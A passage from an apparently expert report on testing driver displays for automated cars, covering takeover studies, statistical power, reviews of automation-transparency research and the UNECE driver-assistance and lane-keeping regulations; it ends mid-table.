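The malfunction also has to be hard to recover from, because if nearly everyone recovers with the old display, the new one has little room to do better. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, chose a scenario in which 59% of drivers had crashed in an earlier study. Their simulated Level 3 car was following another vehicle at 110 km/h when that vehicle changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead. Two faster cars were coming up on the left. Of the 113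 drivers analysed, 63 avoided a collision.

The same study is a reason to recruit a wide range of participants. People who drove more kilometres a year were more likely to succeed, as were those who better remembered a sequence of positions on a grid. Testing only frequent drivers with good memories would probably make any display look better than it is.

### What each measure misses

Recovery is the outcome that matters, but other measures can help explain why a display succeeded or failed.

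| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | How soon the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button | Whether she did the right thing |
| Manoeuvre quality | How hard she braked or swerved, how close she came to a collision, how well she kept her lane | Whether a hard manoeuvre was necessary |
| Collisions | Whether she hit anything | Near misses and luck |
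| Comprehension questions | Whether she can say what the car is doing | Whether she would notice it in time on the road |
| SAGAT | Her answers to questions about the traffic while the simulator is paused | What she would have done next |
| SART | Her own rating of her awareness afterwards | Anything she doesn't know she missed |
| Stated trust | What she says about the car | What she does |
| Observed reliance | Where she looks, and whether she leaves the automation on | Her reasons |

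In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the researcher freezes the simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions such as where the nearest car is. The main advantage is that the answers can be scored as right or wrong. But a pause during an emergency gives the driver time to think, and she may learn from the questions what to look for. A team that wants to know both what drivers noticed and whether they recovered should pause the simulation for one group and let the emergency run for another.

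In SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, people rate how much attention a situation demanded, how much attention they had available and how well they understood the situation. A common version calculates awareness as understanding − (demand − supply). A driver who failed to notice a pedestrian may remember the drive as undemanding and get a high score.

After the drive, Schnebelen and colleagues showed drivers a picture of their own car and the obstacle, and asked them to add the other vehicles they had seen and say how fast each was going. Those who had avoided a collision scored higher on average. This test has right answers and doesn't interrupt the emergency, but it depends on memory, and hindsight can affect the answers.

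Manoeuvre quality is easy to misjudge. Of the 63 successful drivers, 41 stopped or slowed down a lot before changing lanes, while 22 moved between the two fast cars. A score that penalised braking would favour moving between the cars, which was riskier. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* looks at stabilisation time, how long drivers need to settle into steady driving after a takeover. This measure is useful because a driver can avoid the obstacle and lose control a moment later.

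Researchers define and handle collisions differently, even though they seem the most straightforward measure. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, a study with 15 participants, most collisions were with the kerb. In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, the procedure was to end the experiment after a collision and delete the data. Averages calculated that way describe only the drivers who avoided a collision, so a display that caused crashes could still get excellent results. Schnebelen and colleagues counted collisions as failures, but they excluded five people because of technical problems or improper manoeuvres, which included losing control and not responding to the request to take over. A test of a display should count losing control and not responding as failures to recover.

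### The first failure

A driver whose car has worked for months has no reason to expect it to fail today. An experiment can put each participant in that position only once, because after the first failure they know what one looks like, have practised responding to it and suspect that another is coming.

*Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* (2022) shows how to use that one chance. After eight minutes of driving, the researchers fed the car's speed controller a false gap of 1,000 metres, as if the camera had lost the vehicle ahead, and the car began to speed up. They had decided in advance to compare the smallest gap and the number of collisions, and they ended the session once the driver was back in control. However, eight minutes gives drivers little time to start relying on the car, and ending the session there meant the researchers could not observe anything that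 went wrong afterwards.

Every automated drive in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) included a silent failure that put the car on course to hit a motorcycle. The researchers varied the motorcycle's position so that participants couldn't learn where to look, but they had told participants that the system might detect objects wrongly and cause a collision. This design can show how people supervise a car they have reason to doubt, but not what they would do in one they have stopped worrying about.

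Repeating a failure during a test can make a design look better or worse than it is. In *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020), people who had watched a video about the automation did no better at their first failure than people who hadn't, but improved at the second and third, so averaging all three might make the video look useful. At the first failure, only people who had practised in virtual reality with realistic controls kept their lane more steadily.

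*The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* found that people responded faster to more informative takeover cues, but the advantage was largest at the start and shrank over about 40 trials. An average over the whole experiment would therefore understate how much such a cue helps someone who has never needed it before.

Researchers sometimes need to repeat failures, for instance to find out how drivers respond when they have one, two or four seconds before the car leaves the road. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* warns that participants can become highly practised at handling a few specific types of failure, so it covers a wide range of severities. That makes each failure harder to predict, but participants still know that failures happen. The team testing the path display could add more failures after the first, as long as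 it reports those results separately.

Testing drivers on voluntary takeovers can't replace testing how they respond to a first failure. In *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024), drivers averaged 85 km/h during their first voluntary takeover and 76 km/h during a mandatory one.

### More trust and fewer recoveries

Suppose a new display raises trust from 4.5 to 5.5 out of 7, and drivers watch the road less because they expect the display to show them any problem. These recovery rates are invented:

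| | Drivers who recover |
|---|---|
| Old display | 75% |
| New display, when it reveals the failure | 90% |
| New display, when it doesn't | 40% |

If the researchers test only failures that the new display reveals, they will report that it increases both trust and recovery. But if it reveals 60% of failures on real roads, and drivers recover from 90% of those and 40% of the rest, the overall recovery rate will be 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40%, or 70%, which is worse than the old display's 75%. The new display does better only if it reveals more than 70% of failures.

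The effect is plausible. In the Toronto experiment, drivers with takeover requests trusted their car more and never acted before the hazard was unmistakable. Pilots given inaccurate icing advice did worse than pilots with no aid.

A test therefore needs a third group, whose display is wrong. If the display shows the car's planned path as a line, for example, the line could curve round the object while the car, whose steering has failed to respond, drives straight at it. This group needs different people from the other two, because anyone who has already seen the display work or fail in an emergency is no longer facing a first failure.

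### How many drivers the test needs

In Volvo's test, 72% of the drivers whose car ignored the obstacle avoided hitting it. Suppose the team hopes to raise recovery from 70% to 90%. It wants 80% power, meaning that if the display really is that good, eight in ten such experiments would find a significant difference. It also accepts the usual 5% risk of finding one when the display makes no difference. The number of drivers needed in each group is

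n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.7, p₂ is 0.9 and p is their average, 0.8. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power.

- The first term in the bracket is 1.96 × 0.566 = 1.109.
- The second is 0.84 × 0.548 = 0.460.
- Their sum squared is 2.46, and dividing by 0.2², or 0.04, gives 61.5.

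So each group needs 62 drivers, or 186 across the three groups. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 80% to 90%, takes 199 drivers per group.

Many experiments on displays have about a dozen people per group, as Wang and colleagues' did. If a new display raises the recovery rate from 70% to 90%, the expected result with 12 drivers per group is roughly 11 recoveries against 8, which is far from significant. Even if all 12 drivers with the new display recovered, at least five of the others would have to fail for Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for small samples, to give a significant result. An experiment this size therefore has only about a 10% chance of detecting the improvement. Any significant result would also overstate it, because a difference of five drivers is 42 percentage points, more than double the true effect of 20.

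Giving each driver six failures doesn't solve the problem. Twelve drivers would then produce 72 outcomes, but outcomes from the same driver tend to be alike. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the 72 outcomes provide about as much information as 29 independent ones (72 / (1 + 5 × 0.3)). Also, 60 of the 72 would come from drivers who have already had a failure.

Small groups can still show that nobody understands an icon, and they can be useful for measuring reaction times, which takes fewer people than measuring a yes-or-no outcome. But they can't establish that a display is harmless. Even with 62 drivers per group, if 70% recovered with either display, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in recovery rates would run from about 16 points worse to 16 points better.

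### What low-risk simulators leave out

People in a simulator know they can't get hurt, and many experiments also use good weather and a car that drives perfectly until the planned failure. Ebinger and colleagues tested how much such conditions matter. Their 40 drivers could watch YouTube on a tablet while a simulated Level 3 car drove 33 kilometres of motorway. The first drive was sunny and uneventful. The second added heavy rain, four slight swerves and the threat of losing half their pay, though everyone received the full amount.

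| Average | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took manual control | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of looking time spent on the video | 42% | 27% |

These are large differences, although the comparison of takeovers covers only 34 of the drivers and the comparison of looking time only 33. The experiment can't show which change mattered, because the rain, the swerves and the money were introduced together. The swerves are the hardest to interpret because they made the drive seem riskier but also gave drivers direct evidence that the car was driving less well. Some of the lost trust may therefore have nothing to do with risk.

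Everyone also did the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order would have worked against their result, since people usually trust automation more as they use it. That is reasonable, but practice could also have made drivers more ready to take over.

On a third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Trust fell by 31% on average after an early failure and by 35% after a late one, but the difference was not significant. In the group with early failures, drivers watched the road more when the car failed, then went back to the video, and their trust had recovered by the end of the drive. By the time of a second failure later in the same session, drivers may therefore say they trust the car as much as before, even though they now know how it fails.

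Designers cannot use a recovery rate from a calm simulator to predict the rate on a wet motorway. Drivers may do better on the road because they are more watchful, or worse because rain makes the hazard harder to see. A comparison between two displays is more likely to hold, but it could change too, since a display that draws drivers' attention away from a film helps less if they are already watching the road. The team should repeat the comparison with bad weather and with something at stake, changing one at a time.

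Details of the distracting task can also matter. Ebinger and colleagues noticed that having to pause the video by hand complicated people's response to a failure. A car that pauses the video itself would remove that step, so the test should match what the real car does.

### Testing whether users understand the display

Testing comprehension is much cheaper than testing recovery, so it makes sense to do it first. Experts can check a display against a list of design rules, such as the checklist in *Test and Evaluation Methods for Human-Machine Interfaces of Automated Vehicles*, but they can't learn from this what an ordinary driver will believe.

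Researchers in Munich and Ulm developed a short test of this for Level 2 cars. Liu, Figalová and Bengler (2022), in *Transparency Assessment on Level 2 Automated Vehicle HMIs*, showed people a picture of a dashboard display and timed how long they took to click "Yes, I understand" or "No, I do not understand". Participants then answered five questions:

1. Is the system controlling the car's speed and distance?
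2. Is it steering?
3. Has it detected the vehicle in front?
4. Has it detected the lane markings?
5. Can the driver switch on the automation that does both tasks?

The score is zero for anyone who clicks "No". Otherwise, it is

score = share of correct answers × (1 − time taken / longest time taken by anyone)

In the first trial of the method, 33 people each saw ten pictures of displays from BMW, Tesla and Volkswagen cars. The scores did not differ significantly between makes. People with experience of driver assistance scored about 0.12 points higher than novices on a scale from 0 to 1.

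People's ratings of how easy the displays were to understand correlated only weakly with their scores (0.25). Novices rated the BMW display slightly higher than experienced users did (0.71 vs. 0.67) but scored lower (0.32 vs. 0.45).

The method can also identify which icon caused a mistake. Volkswagen's display showed a small picture of a vehicle whether or not the car had detected one ahead, and some participants took the picture as evidence that the car had detected one.

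The formula is flawed because speed can make up for wrong answers. Suppose the slowest participant took 20 seconds. Someone who takes 10 seconds and gets everything right scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.50. Someone who takes 2 seconds and gets two of the five answers wrong scores 0.6 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.54, even though they may think the car is steering when it isn't. One very slow person also raises everybody else's score. It would be better to report accuracy and time separately, and to list the mistakes people made.

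The test uses still pictures, and a driver who can read a display when asked may not look at it on the road. In *Transparency Assessment of Automated Vehicle Human-Machine Interface*, Liu (2024) used the method in a driving simulator and tried to replace the timing with continuous measures of mental effort. In a study of 12 people, brain activity did not differ significantly between a clear display and two more confusing ones, but heart and skin measurements did in a later experiment.

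Comprehension also mattered in the simulator. Some drivers thought the automated steering was on when it was only on standby, so nobody was steering and their car drifted far from the centre of the lane. Liu suggests that regulators could one day require a minimum score. That would be premature because this work doesn't show what score is enough for drivers to recover from a malfunction.

### What a reviewer should ask for

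A reviewer who can ask for only one figure should ask how many drivers recovered at their first failure with each display. If the manufacturer can supply more, these are worth having:

- the test plan, dated before the first session, with the definition of recovery and the result that would have rejected the display
- the exact words used to tell drivers about possible failures, and a list of any failures they practised
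- a description of what the comparison group saw, heard and learned
- the number of people left out of each group and the reasons, with collisions and missing responses counted as failures
- the confidence interval for the difference in recovery, including how much harm it leaves possible
- the slowest takeover times as well as the average
- the recovery rate when the display was wrong, frozen or blank, and an estimate of how often that will happen on the road
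- the number of times drivers intervened when nothing was wrong
- trust ratings from before the first failure, alongside records of where drivers were looking
- the results for older people, new owners and people who drive little
- a repeat of the main comparison in bad weather, on a test track or by a team that the manufacturer doesn't employ

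## Whether transparency helps recovery across studies

Researchers have tested transparency with people supervising drones, running nuclear plants, pricing apartments and driving. Many of the experiments are too small to support firm conclusions on their own, so several reviews have examined them together. The reviews generally find that transparency helps, but a display can improve overall performance while making people worse at catching the system's mistakes.

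An experiment that reports only total accuracy can count a more transparent display as an improvement even if it leads users to follow more bad advice. Suppose a system gives 100 pieces of advice, 90 of them right. With a plain display, users accept 82 of the 90 right ones and reject 7 of the 10 wrong ones, so they make 89 good decisions. With a more transparent display, they accept 88 and reject 5, so they make 93 good decisions but follow bad advice five times instead of three.

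### What the reviews found

Bhaskara (2017) reviewed five studies for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*. People generally performed better when an automated agent showed its reasoning, but in some studies, adding further information made them perform worse. Only one study measured situation awareness, which improved when the display included the agent's reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when it also included uncertainty.

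*Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft, 2020) is another review of five studies. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reports that the earlier review found emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation accurately, and weaker evidence that it improves awareness. The earlier review also found a possible increase in mental workload, based on pupil size in one study. More transparency did not consistently lead to better performance.

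The 2022 review by Van de Merwe and colleagues is the broadest of the three. They searched for experiments in safety-critical work published between 2000 and January 2021, found 1,714 articles and kept 17, the oldest from 2014. Nine were military, and only two concerned cars. The effects of transparency depended on what participants had to do.

| Task | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
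|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, reject or choose between an agent's proposals | 6 | Measured once, with mixed results | No change | Mostly more accurate; response times varied |
| Supervise the automation and step in when needed | 5 | Better or unchanged | Mostly lower | Mostly better |
| Only watch the automation | 6 | Mixed | Mixed | Hardly measured |

Across all three tasks, workload rose in only two studies. In one, people spent longer looking at the display. In the other, the increase came mainly from ratings of physical workload, which the researchers attributed to the extra text people had to read.

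The evidence for the overall trend is weaker than the table may suggest. Twelve of the studies used students or other people who did not do the job being studied, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The studies also reported their statistics so differently that van de Merwe and colleagues could not combine them into a single estimate.

### How many studies tested a system that was wrong

The 2022 review does not state how many of its 17 studies recorded whether people correctly rejected what the automation proposed or did. A rough count from its descriptions of the results gives at least five. Three found that transparency helped, and two found no difference. The six studies in which people only watched could not have tested recovery, because nobody had to intervene.

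One of the five studies comes closest to testing recovery. Participants supervised a simple robot and had to put it back on its track whenever it went off. Some of the robot's messages reported what it had detected and what it was doing, while others also included the outcome its action was meant to avoid. The longer messages increased participants' workload but did not affect their awareness or performance.

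In most of the other studies where the system gave wrong advice, people evaluated plans. Rejecting a bad plan is easier than recovering from a failure, because people reviewing a plan know they have to make a decision and can make it before anything has gone wrong. A driver whose car has failed to detect a pedestrian must first notice that she needs to act. Evidence that a display helps people reject bad plans is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't show that the same display would help the driver.

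### Planning for unmanned vehicles

Mercado and colleagues (2016) ran one of the three experiments in which transparency helped. Participants defended a military base using unmanned land, sea and air vehicles. An agent proposed plans based on the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, and participants had to choose the best one. The three displays added the levels of the transparency model one at a time: the first showed the basic plan, the second added the reasoning, and the third added projected outcomes and uncertainty.

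With more transparency, people accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the incorrect ones, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. A similar experiment also found that people made more correct decisions. The effects on people's opinions were less consistent. Bhaskara reports that in Mercado's experiment, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty, whereas in another study, showing the agent's reasoning raised trust but showing uncertainty did not.

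A later experiment also varied how often the advice was wrong. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people 120 missions each. For each mission, they had up to 60 seconds to choose between two vehicles, weighing travel time, fuel and how easily others could discover each one. An automated adviser recommended one of the two, and its advice was correct in either 65% or 90% of missions.

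A map showed hazards, such as thunderstorms, and how much each would affect a vehicle on its route. When the adviser made a mistake, it left out a hazard or miscalculated its effect. The simpler of two displays gave the adviser's final scores for each vehicle. The fuller display also showed which hazards the adviser had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each. An omitted hazard therefore appeared as a missing symbol, much like the missing box around a pedestrian the car has not detected.

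When the advice was correct, people using the fuller display both accepted it and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate 94% of the time, compared with 88% for the simpler display. Their correct decisions took 13.5 seconds on average instead of 18. The benefit was largest with the less reliable adviser.

The fuller display did not make people better at rejecting wrong advice. When the adviser was 90% reliable, people rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations with the fuller display and 67% with the simpler one. With the fuller display and the less reliable adviser, they rejected 76% of wrong recommendations, presumably because they had learned to check the advice.

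The figures for the 90% adviser are rough because they rest on at most 12 bad plans per person. They give no sign that the fuller display helped people catch mistakes, though they don't show that it did harm. This result is less favourable than Mercado's, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Gegoff and colleagues left out the least transparent kind of display because earlier studies had shown that it worked poorly. Some information about the agent's reasoning may help people catch errors, while further detail adds little.

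### Licensed nuclear operators

In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) ran three experiments in which licensed crews operated a full simulator of a nuclear power plant.

In the first two experiments, the automation worked on individual parts of the plant. It included controllers, protections and interlocks, which prevent equipment from operating in unsafe conditions. The transparent design showed the automation's activity beside the component concerned, and had separate displays for examining controllers and programs in detail. In the second experiment, spoken messages also described this activity.

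With these designs, operators responded faster when something upset the plant, detected more deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the work less complex, according to van de Merwe and colleagues' summary of the results. Operators also rated their awareness higher in the second experiment, where the spoken message explained why equipment had failed, but not in the first, where they learned only what had failed.

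In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures, starting the plant from cold by itself while the operators monitored it and intervened if it was interrupted. The transparent design gave them two extra displays showing the current step, any alerts, the actions still to come and a history of completed actions. Without it, they had to work out what was happening from the plant's readings.

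This time transparency didn't help. Awareness, workload and the number of goals achieved stayed about the same, but operators detected fewer deviations and checked the system's information less. Skraaning and Jamieson advise designers to be cautious about assuming that transparency will help with automation that acts as an agent.

However, in the third experiment, unlike the others, the automation had taken over whole procedures and the information about it was on separate displays. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators may not have been able to monitor the plant and the automation at the same time, and that the extra displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant. If so, the same information might have helped had it been part of the plant display. Testing this would require comparing the two layouts with the same automation.

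A self-driving car is more like the automation in the third experiment, because it takes over the whole task. A separate screen explaining the car's plan could draw the driver's eyes away from the road. A path projected onto the road at least keeps the explanation close to what the driver has to check.

The nuclear results also only partly concern automation malfunctions. Operators must notice a deviation in the plant to recover, but the plant can deviate while the automation is working as designed.

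### When seeing the workings makes errors harder to correct

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested transparency on 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple statistical model. The shorter version of the model added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot, then adjusted the total by a fixed amount, while the longer version used eight features. Some participants saw the model's workings, and others saw only the predicted price. Both versions predicted the same price for nearly every apartment, so only the presentation differed.

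To test whether people would correct a large error, the researchers included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model didn't account for this mismatch, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its prediction and made it far too high. People who saw the model's workings could have spotted the error more easily, but they stayed closer to the prediction than people who didn't see them.

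| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Effect of showing the workings on correcting the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices reduced to a tenth | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they heard about the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants saw a message when an apartment was unusual | Worse without the message; no significant difference with it |

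Another test apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms. In the first two experiments, people with no model estimated its price best, and people who saw the model's workings estimated it worst, but every version of the model helped with ordinary apartments. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model understood it better in the sense that they could predict its output more accurately than anyone else, but they were no better at noticing when it was wrong.

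The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance and found the harmful effect in three separate groups of people, which is stronger evidence than most experiments on transparency provide. The main limitation is that the task used non-experts who received the same payment whatever they answered, and the errors all came from one quirk of one simple model. A nuclear operator may still benefit from seeing that a valve has closed, even if seeing a model's multipliers does not help people price apartments.

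### Newer studies of AI advice

In the first apartment experiment, people said they were slightly more confident in the transparent two-feature model than in the opaque eight-feature one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they followed both equally closely. In the second experiment, even stated confidence did not differ significantly between the models.

Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 people in South Korea about an AI system they used. Those who found the system more explainable tended to say they understood it better, and those who said they understood it better tended to trust it more. Those who trusted it more were also more likely to say that their trust matched the system's performance.

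Rehman did not measure how well any of the systems performed, and acknowledges that the survey doesn't show whether people's trust was calibrated. Someone who trusts an unreliable system far too much could honestly give the same answers as someone with good judgement. Rehman also cites earlier research in which explanations increased people's confidence in AI outputs without making their judgements more accurate.

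Experiments that measure decisions are more informative, though their results are mixed. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had people avoid collisions between ships with the help of an imperfect aid. People performed better when the instructions beforehand explained which information the aid used, because they followed its advice more often. That helps only as long as the advice is usually right. In a second experiment, showing the aid's confidence beside its recommendations had no benefit.

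*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) reports that additional information improved performance only when it came with a recommendation. Displays meant for silent failures can't recommend an action, so the information they add may not improve performance.

A 2026 report from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory examined handoffs of tasks between people and automation. Situation awareness was best when the display was opaque and the handoffs were voluntary. The kind of handoff also affected trust, but transparency alone did not significantly increase it. Users can rarely choose when to take over during a malfunction, so the combination that gave the best situation awareness may not be available when they need it most.

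### Four possible reasons for the mixed results

If the same kind of information helps in one experiment but not in another, a designer needs to know why. At least four explanations are possible, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Information overload | People miss more errors as the amount of information increases |
| Added credibility | People check the system less because it appears to explain itself |
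| The wrong information | Results depend on what the display shows, even if the amount is similar |
| Too little time | The benefit disappears under a short deadline and returns under a longer one |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues favour information overload as the explanation. They think people who saw the workings were too busy with the numbers to notice the strange apartment, which would explain why a message pointing it out removed their disadvantage. Making their own estimates first may also have helped people notice it.

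That fits, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found that the number of features had no strong effect on whether people corrected the model's mistakes. If too many numbers were the problem, eight multipliers should have been clearly worse than two. The eight-multiplier version did produce the worst estimates on ordinary apartments, though the researchers noticed this only afterward. The message is also a weak test of that explanation, because a direct instruction to consider the unusual layout could help people who had stopped checking for any reason.

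Evidence from the other experiments is mixed. Bhaskara's 2017 review included studies in which extra information made performance worse. Yet Gegoff's participants reported a lower workload with the display that showed more information, perhaps because it used symbols and bars rather than the text of earlier designs. So overload may depend more on how a display presents information than on how much it includes.

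Showing an automated system's reasoning might make it seem more credible and people less inclined to check it. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), people checked the automation less and decided faster when it was more transparent. When a mission was riskier, they checked it more and rejected more of its wrong advice.

A good display can make each check quicker, so less checking isn't always a bad sign. Gegoff's participants were faster and better at using correct advice with the fuller display, but they didn't report trusting the adviser more. In the apartment experiments, people followed the transparent two-feature model no more closely than the opaque eight-feature one on ordinary cases. If seeing how the model worked had made it seem generally more credible, they should have followed it more closely in all cases. This is evidence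 against added credibility as an explanation for the apartment results, but added credibility could still have influenced the people choosing vehicles.

Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people paid less attention to the details once the adviser had proved reliable. They note that their data can't show whether people didn't look at the evidence of an error or looked at it without understanding it. Recording eye movements would help distinguish the two.

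The idea that transparency fails when it gives people the wrong information has the most direct support. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment with an automated adviser that was 75% reliable. Everyone used both a simple display and a fuller one that explained the adviser's calculations, and half also saw its confidence. Explaining the calculations made people more accurate, but showing the confidence did not. People rejected more advice when confidence was low, so they were paying attention to it, but they rejected more of the correct advice as well as more of the wrong advice and gained nothing overall.

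The difference is that people could check the calculations against the map, while a confidence figure didn't show them what might be wrong. Research cited by Rehman similarly suggests that an explanation is useful mainly if it lets people verify the answer. The apartment model's workings did not do this well, because they showed how much each bathroom added but not that the model ignored the relationship between bathrooms and bedrooms. The message about the unusual layout supplied that missing information, so it supports the idea that people need to be able to verify the answer as much as it supports overload.

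Time pressure can't explain the errors in Gegoff's experiment, because people took 18 seconds or less on average to make correct decisions and had 60 seconds available. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, whenever participants' trust seemed inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not make them more accurate, although transparency did.

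The unmanned-vehicle experiments varied how reliable the advice was, how risky the mission was and what the display showed, but they did not compare short and long deadlines. So they can't show how much of the benefit of transparency would remain in an emergency, such as when a driver has four seconds to respond.

An experiment could separate the four explanations by giving people wrong advice under a short and a long deadline, with a simple and a detailed display, and recording where they looked. The details of each mistake would then indicate its cause.

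| What a person does before accepting wrong advice | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Looks at many parts of the display but passes over the one that reveals the error | Information overload |
| Decides early, without looking at the evidence | Added credibility |
| Looks at everything, but nothing on the display reveals the error | The wrong information |
| Is still looking when time runs out | Too little time |

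The second row needs a comparison between displays, since people may also decide early because the advice has usually been right. If early decisions are just as common with the simple display, the adviser's record explains them better than the added credibility of its reasoning does.

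## What laws and standards require

Most of the laws below list what a system must show and leave the timing to the manufacturer, who must then convince an official that the design is safe. None sets a minimum share of users who must recover from a malfunction.

In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority must approve a car model before anyone can sell it, a process called *type approval*. Many of the technical rules come from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose regulations also apply well outside Europe.

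### Driver assistance: UN Regulation 171

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems. It became part of EU type-approval law on 1 September 2025, according to NQA's *EU Regulation 2025/1122* (2025).

Under the regulation, a system is either off or on. When it is on, it is either *active*, meaning that it is helping to drive, or on *stand-by*, meaning that it isn't. The car must show the driver which of these applies, and must also inform her about:

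- a manoeuvre it is making or intends to make
- an action she needs to take
- a limit it has reached or has detected ahead
- a fault it has detected

The status display must look clearly different from that of any Level 3 system in the same car, which might have helped the drivers in Gothenburg. When the driver turns the system off, the car must not switch to another system that keeps steering or controlling the speed. If she brakes harder than the system does, speed control must stop until she restarts it. But the regulation doesn't specify whether steering assistance continues after she brakes, so car makers can continue to differ on this.

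The car must notify the driver "immediately" when it detects that it has passed a limit, and "with appropriate lead time" when it detects one ahead. The regulation does not specify a time in seconds. For many messages, designers may choose between light, sound and vibration. If a fault disables the whole system, a silent warning light can be enough.

UNECE distinguishes between what a system "shall" do and what it "shall aim to" do, which it might not always achieve. Detecting its own limits is something the system "shall aim to" do. If the car cannot detect a particular limit, the manufacturer must document this and convince the authority that the system is still safe. This is the closest the regulation comes to addressing silent failures, but it does not require the display to show anything. The manufacturer must also give owners free information describing the limits, though UNECE concedes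 that it can't guarantee drivers will understand it.

The rules on inattention are much more precise. If a driver looks away at 120 km/h and keeps looking away, these are the latest times at which the car must respond:

| Time since she looked away | What the car must do | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask her to look at the road | 167 m |
| 8 s | Ask more insistently, with sound or vibration | 267 m |
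| 13 s | Instruct her to take control at once | 433 m |
| 18 s | Start bringing itself to a safe stop | 600 m |

Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away from the road, so a display that takes a long time to read can trigger a warning. A driver who looks back at the road for as little as a fifth of a second can count as paying attention again, though manufacturers must have a way to deal with drivers who keep glancing away.

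To check compliance, the authority audits the manufacturer's documents, and the car is tested on a track and on public roads. The manufacturer must also monitor the system once customers are using it.

### Amendments that allow hands-off driving

The original UN R171 regulation requires a warning after a driver's hands have been off the wheel for 5 seconds, or 10 seconds if the driver is watching the road. A first series of amendments, binding since 26 September 2025 according to the United Nations (2025), lets approved systems skip these warnings in some conditions and start manoeuvres themselves. *UN R171* (2024), on the vehicle-rules website GlobalAutoRegs, summarises the changes.

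UNECE's member countries adopted a second series of amendments in June 2026. It extends system-initiated manoeuvres to roads other than motorways and strengthens driver monitoring. Amendments take effect only after a six-month objection period, so this series was not yet in force in early October.

When a UNECE working party discussed the second series in January, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked a similar question. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the chair of the task force answered that each series added new uses and was not meant to fix safety problems. This answer explains why the rules keep changing, but it isn't evidence that the earlier versions were safe.

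The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objects to hands-off driving and to relying on a camera that checks where the driver is looking. It argues in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that someone can look at the road while thinking about something else. UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that monitoring systems can't directly detect a wandering mind.

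Volvo's test-track experiments support the second objection better than the first. Many drivers crashed with their eyes on the road, and holding the wheel didn't detectably help, so bringing back hands-on warnings might not solve the problem.

### Automated lane keeping: UN Regulation 157

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. The 2023 version raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added rules for lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022).

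This regulation calls a takeover request a *transition demand*. If the car knows in advance that its automation will have to stop, it must make the request early enough that it can still halt before that point without the driver's help. If something unexpected happens, the car must make the request when it detects the problem.

The request must include a picture of hands on a steering wheel. Any built-in screen the driver is using for something else, such as a film, must switch off automatically at the same time. Within four seconds, the request must become more insistent and include vibration if the car is moving.

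The car keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which normally means slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. It must usually wait at least ten seconds after the request, but it can start at once after a severe failure. The authority checks all this through an audit and driving tests. The designer chooses the wording, the sounds and the exact form of the vibration.

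The Level 3 alert sequence designed earlier for the roadworks would narrowly fail these requirements. It correctly waits ten seconds before braking, but it takes five seconds to become more insistent, which is too long, and it lacks the required picture.

### A compliant alert that comes too late

Suppose a Level 2 car is travelling at 120 km/h towards roadworks that are not on its map. The driver has one hand on the wheel and is reading a phone in the other, so the car does not give a hands-on warning. The distances and the rate of drift are invented.

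| Time since she looked down | Event |
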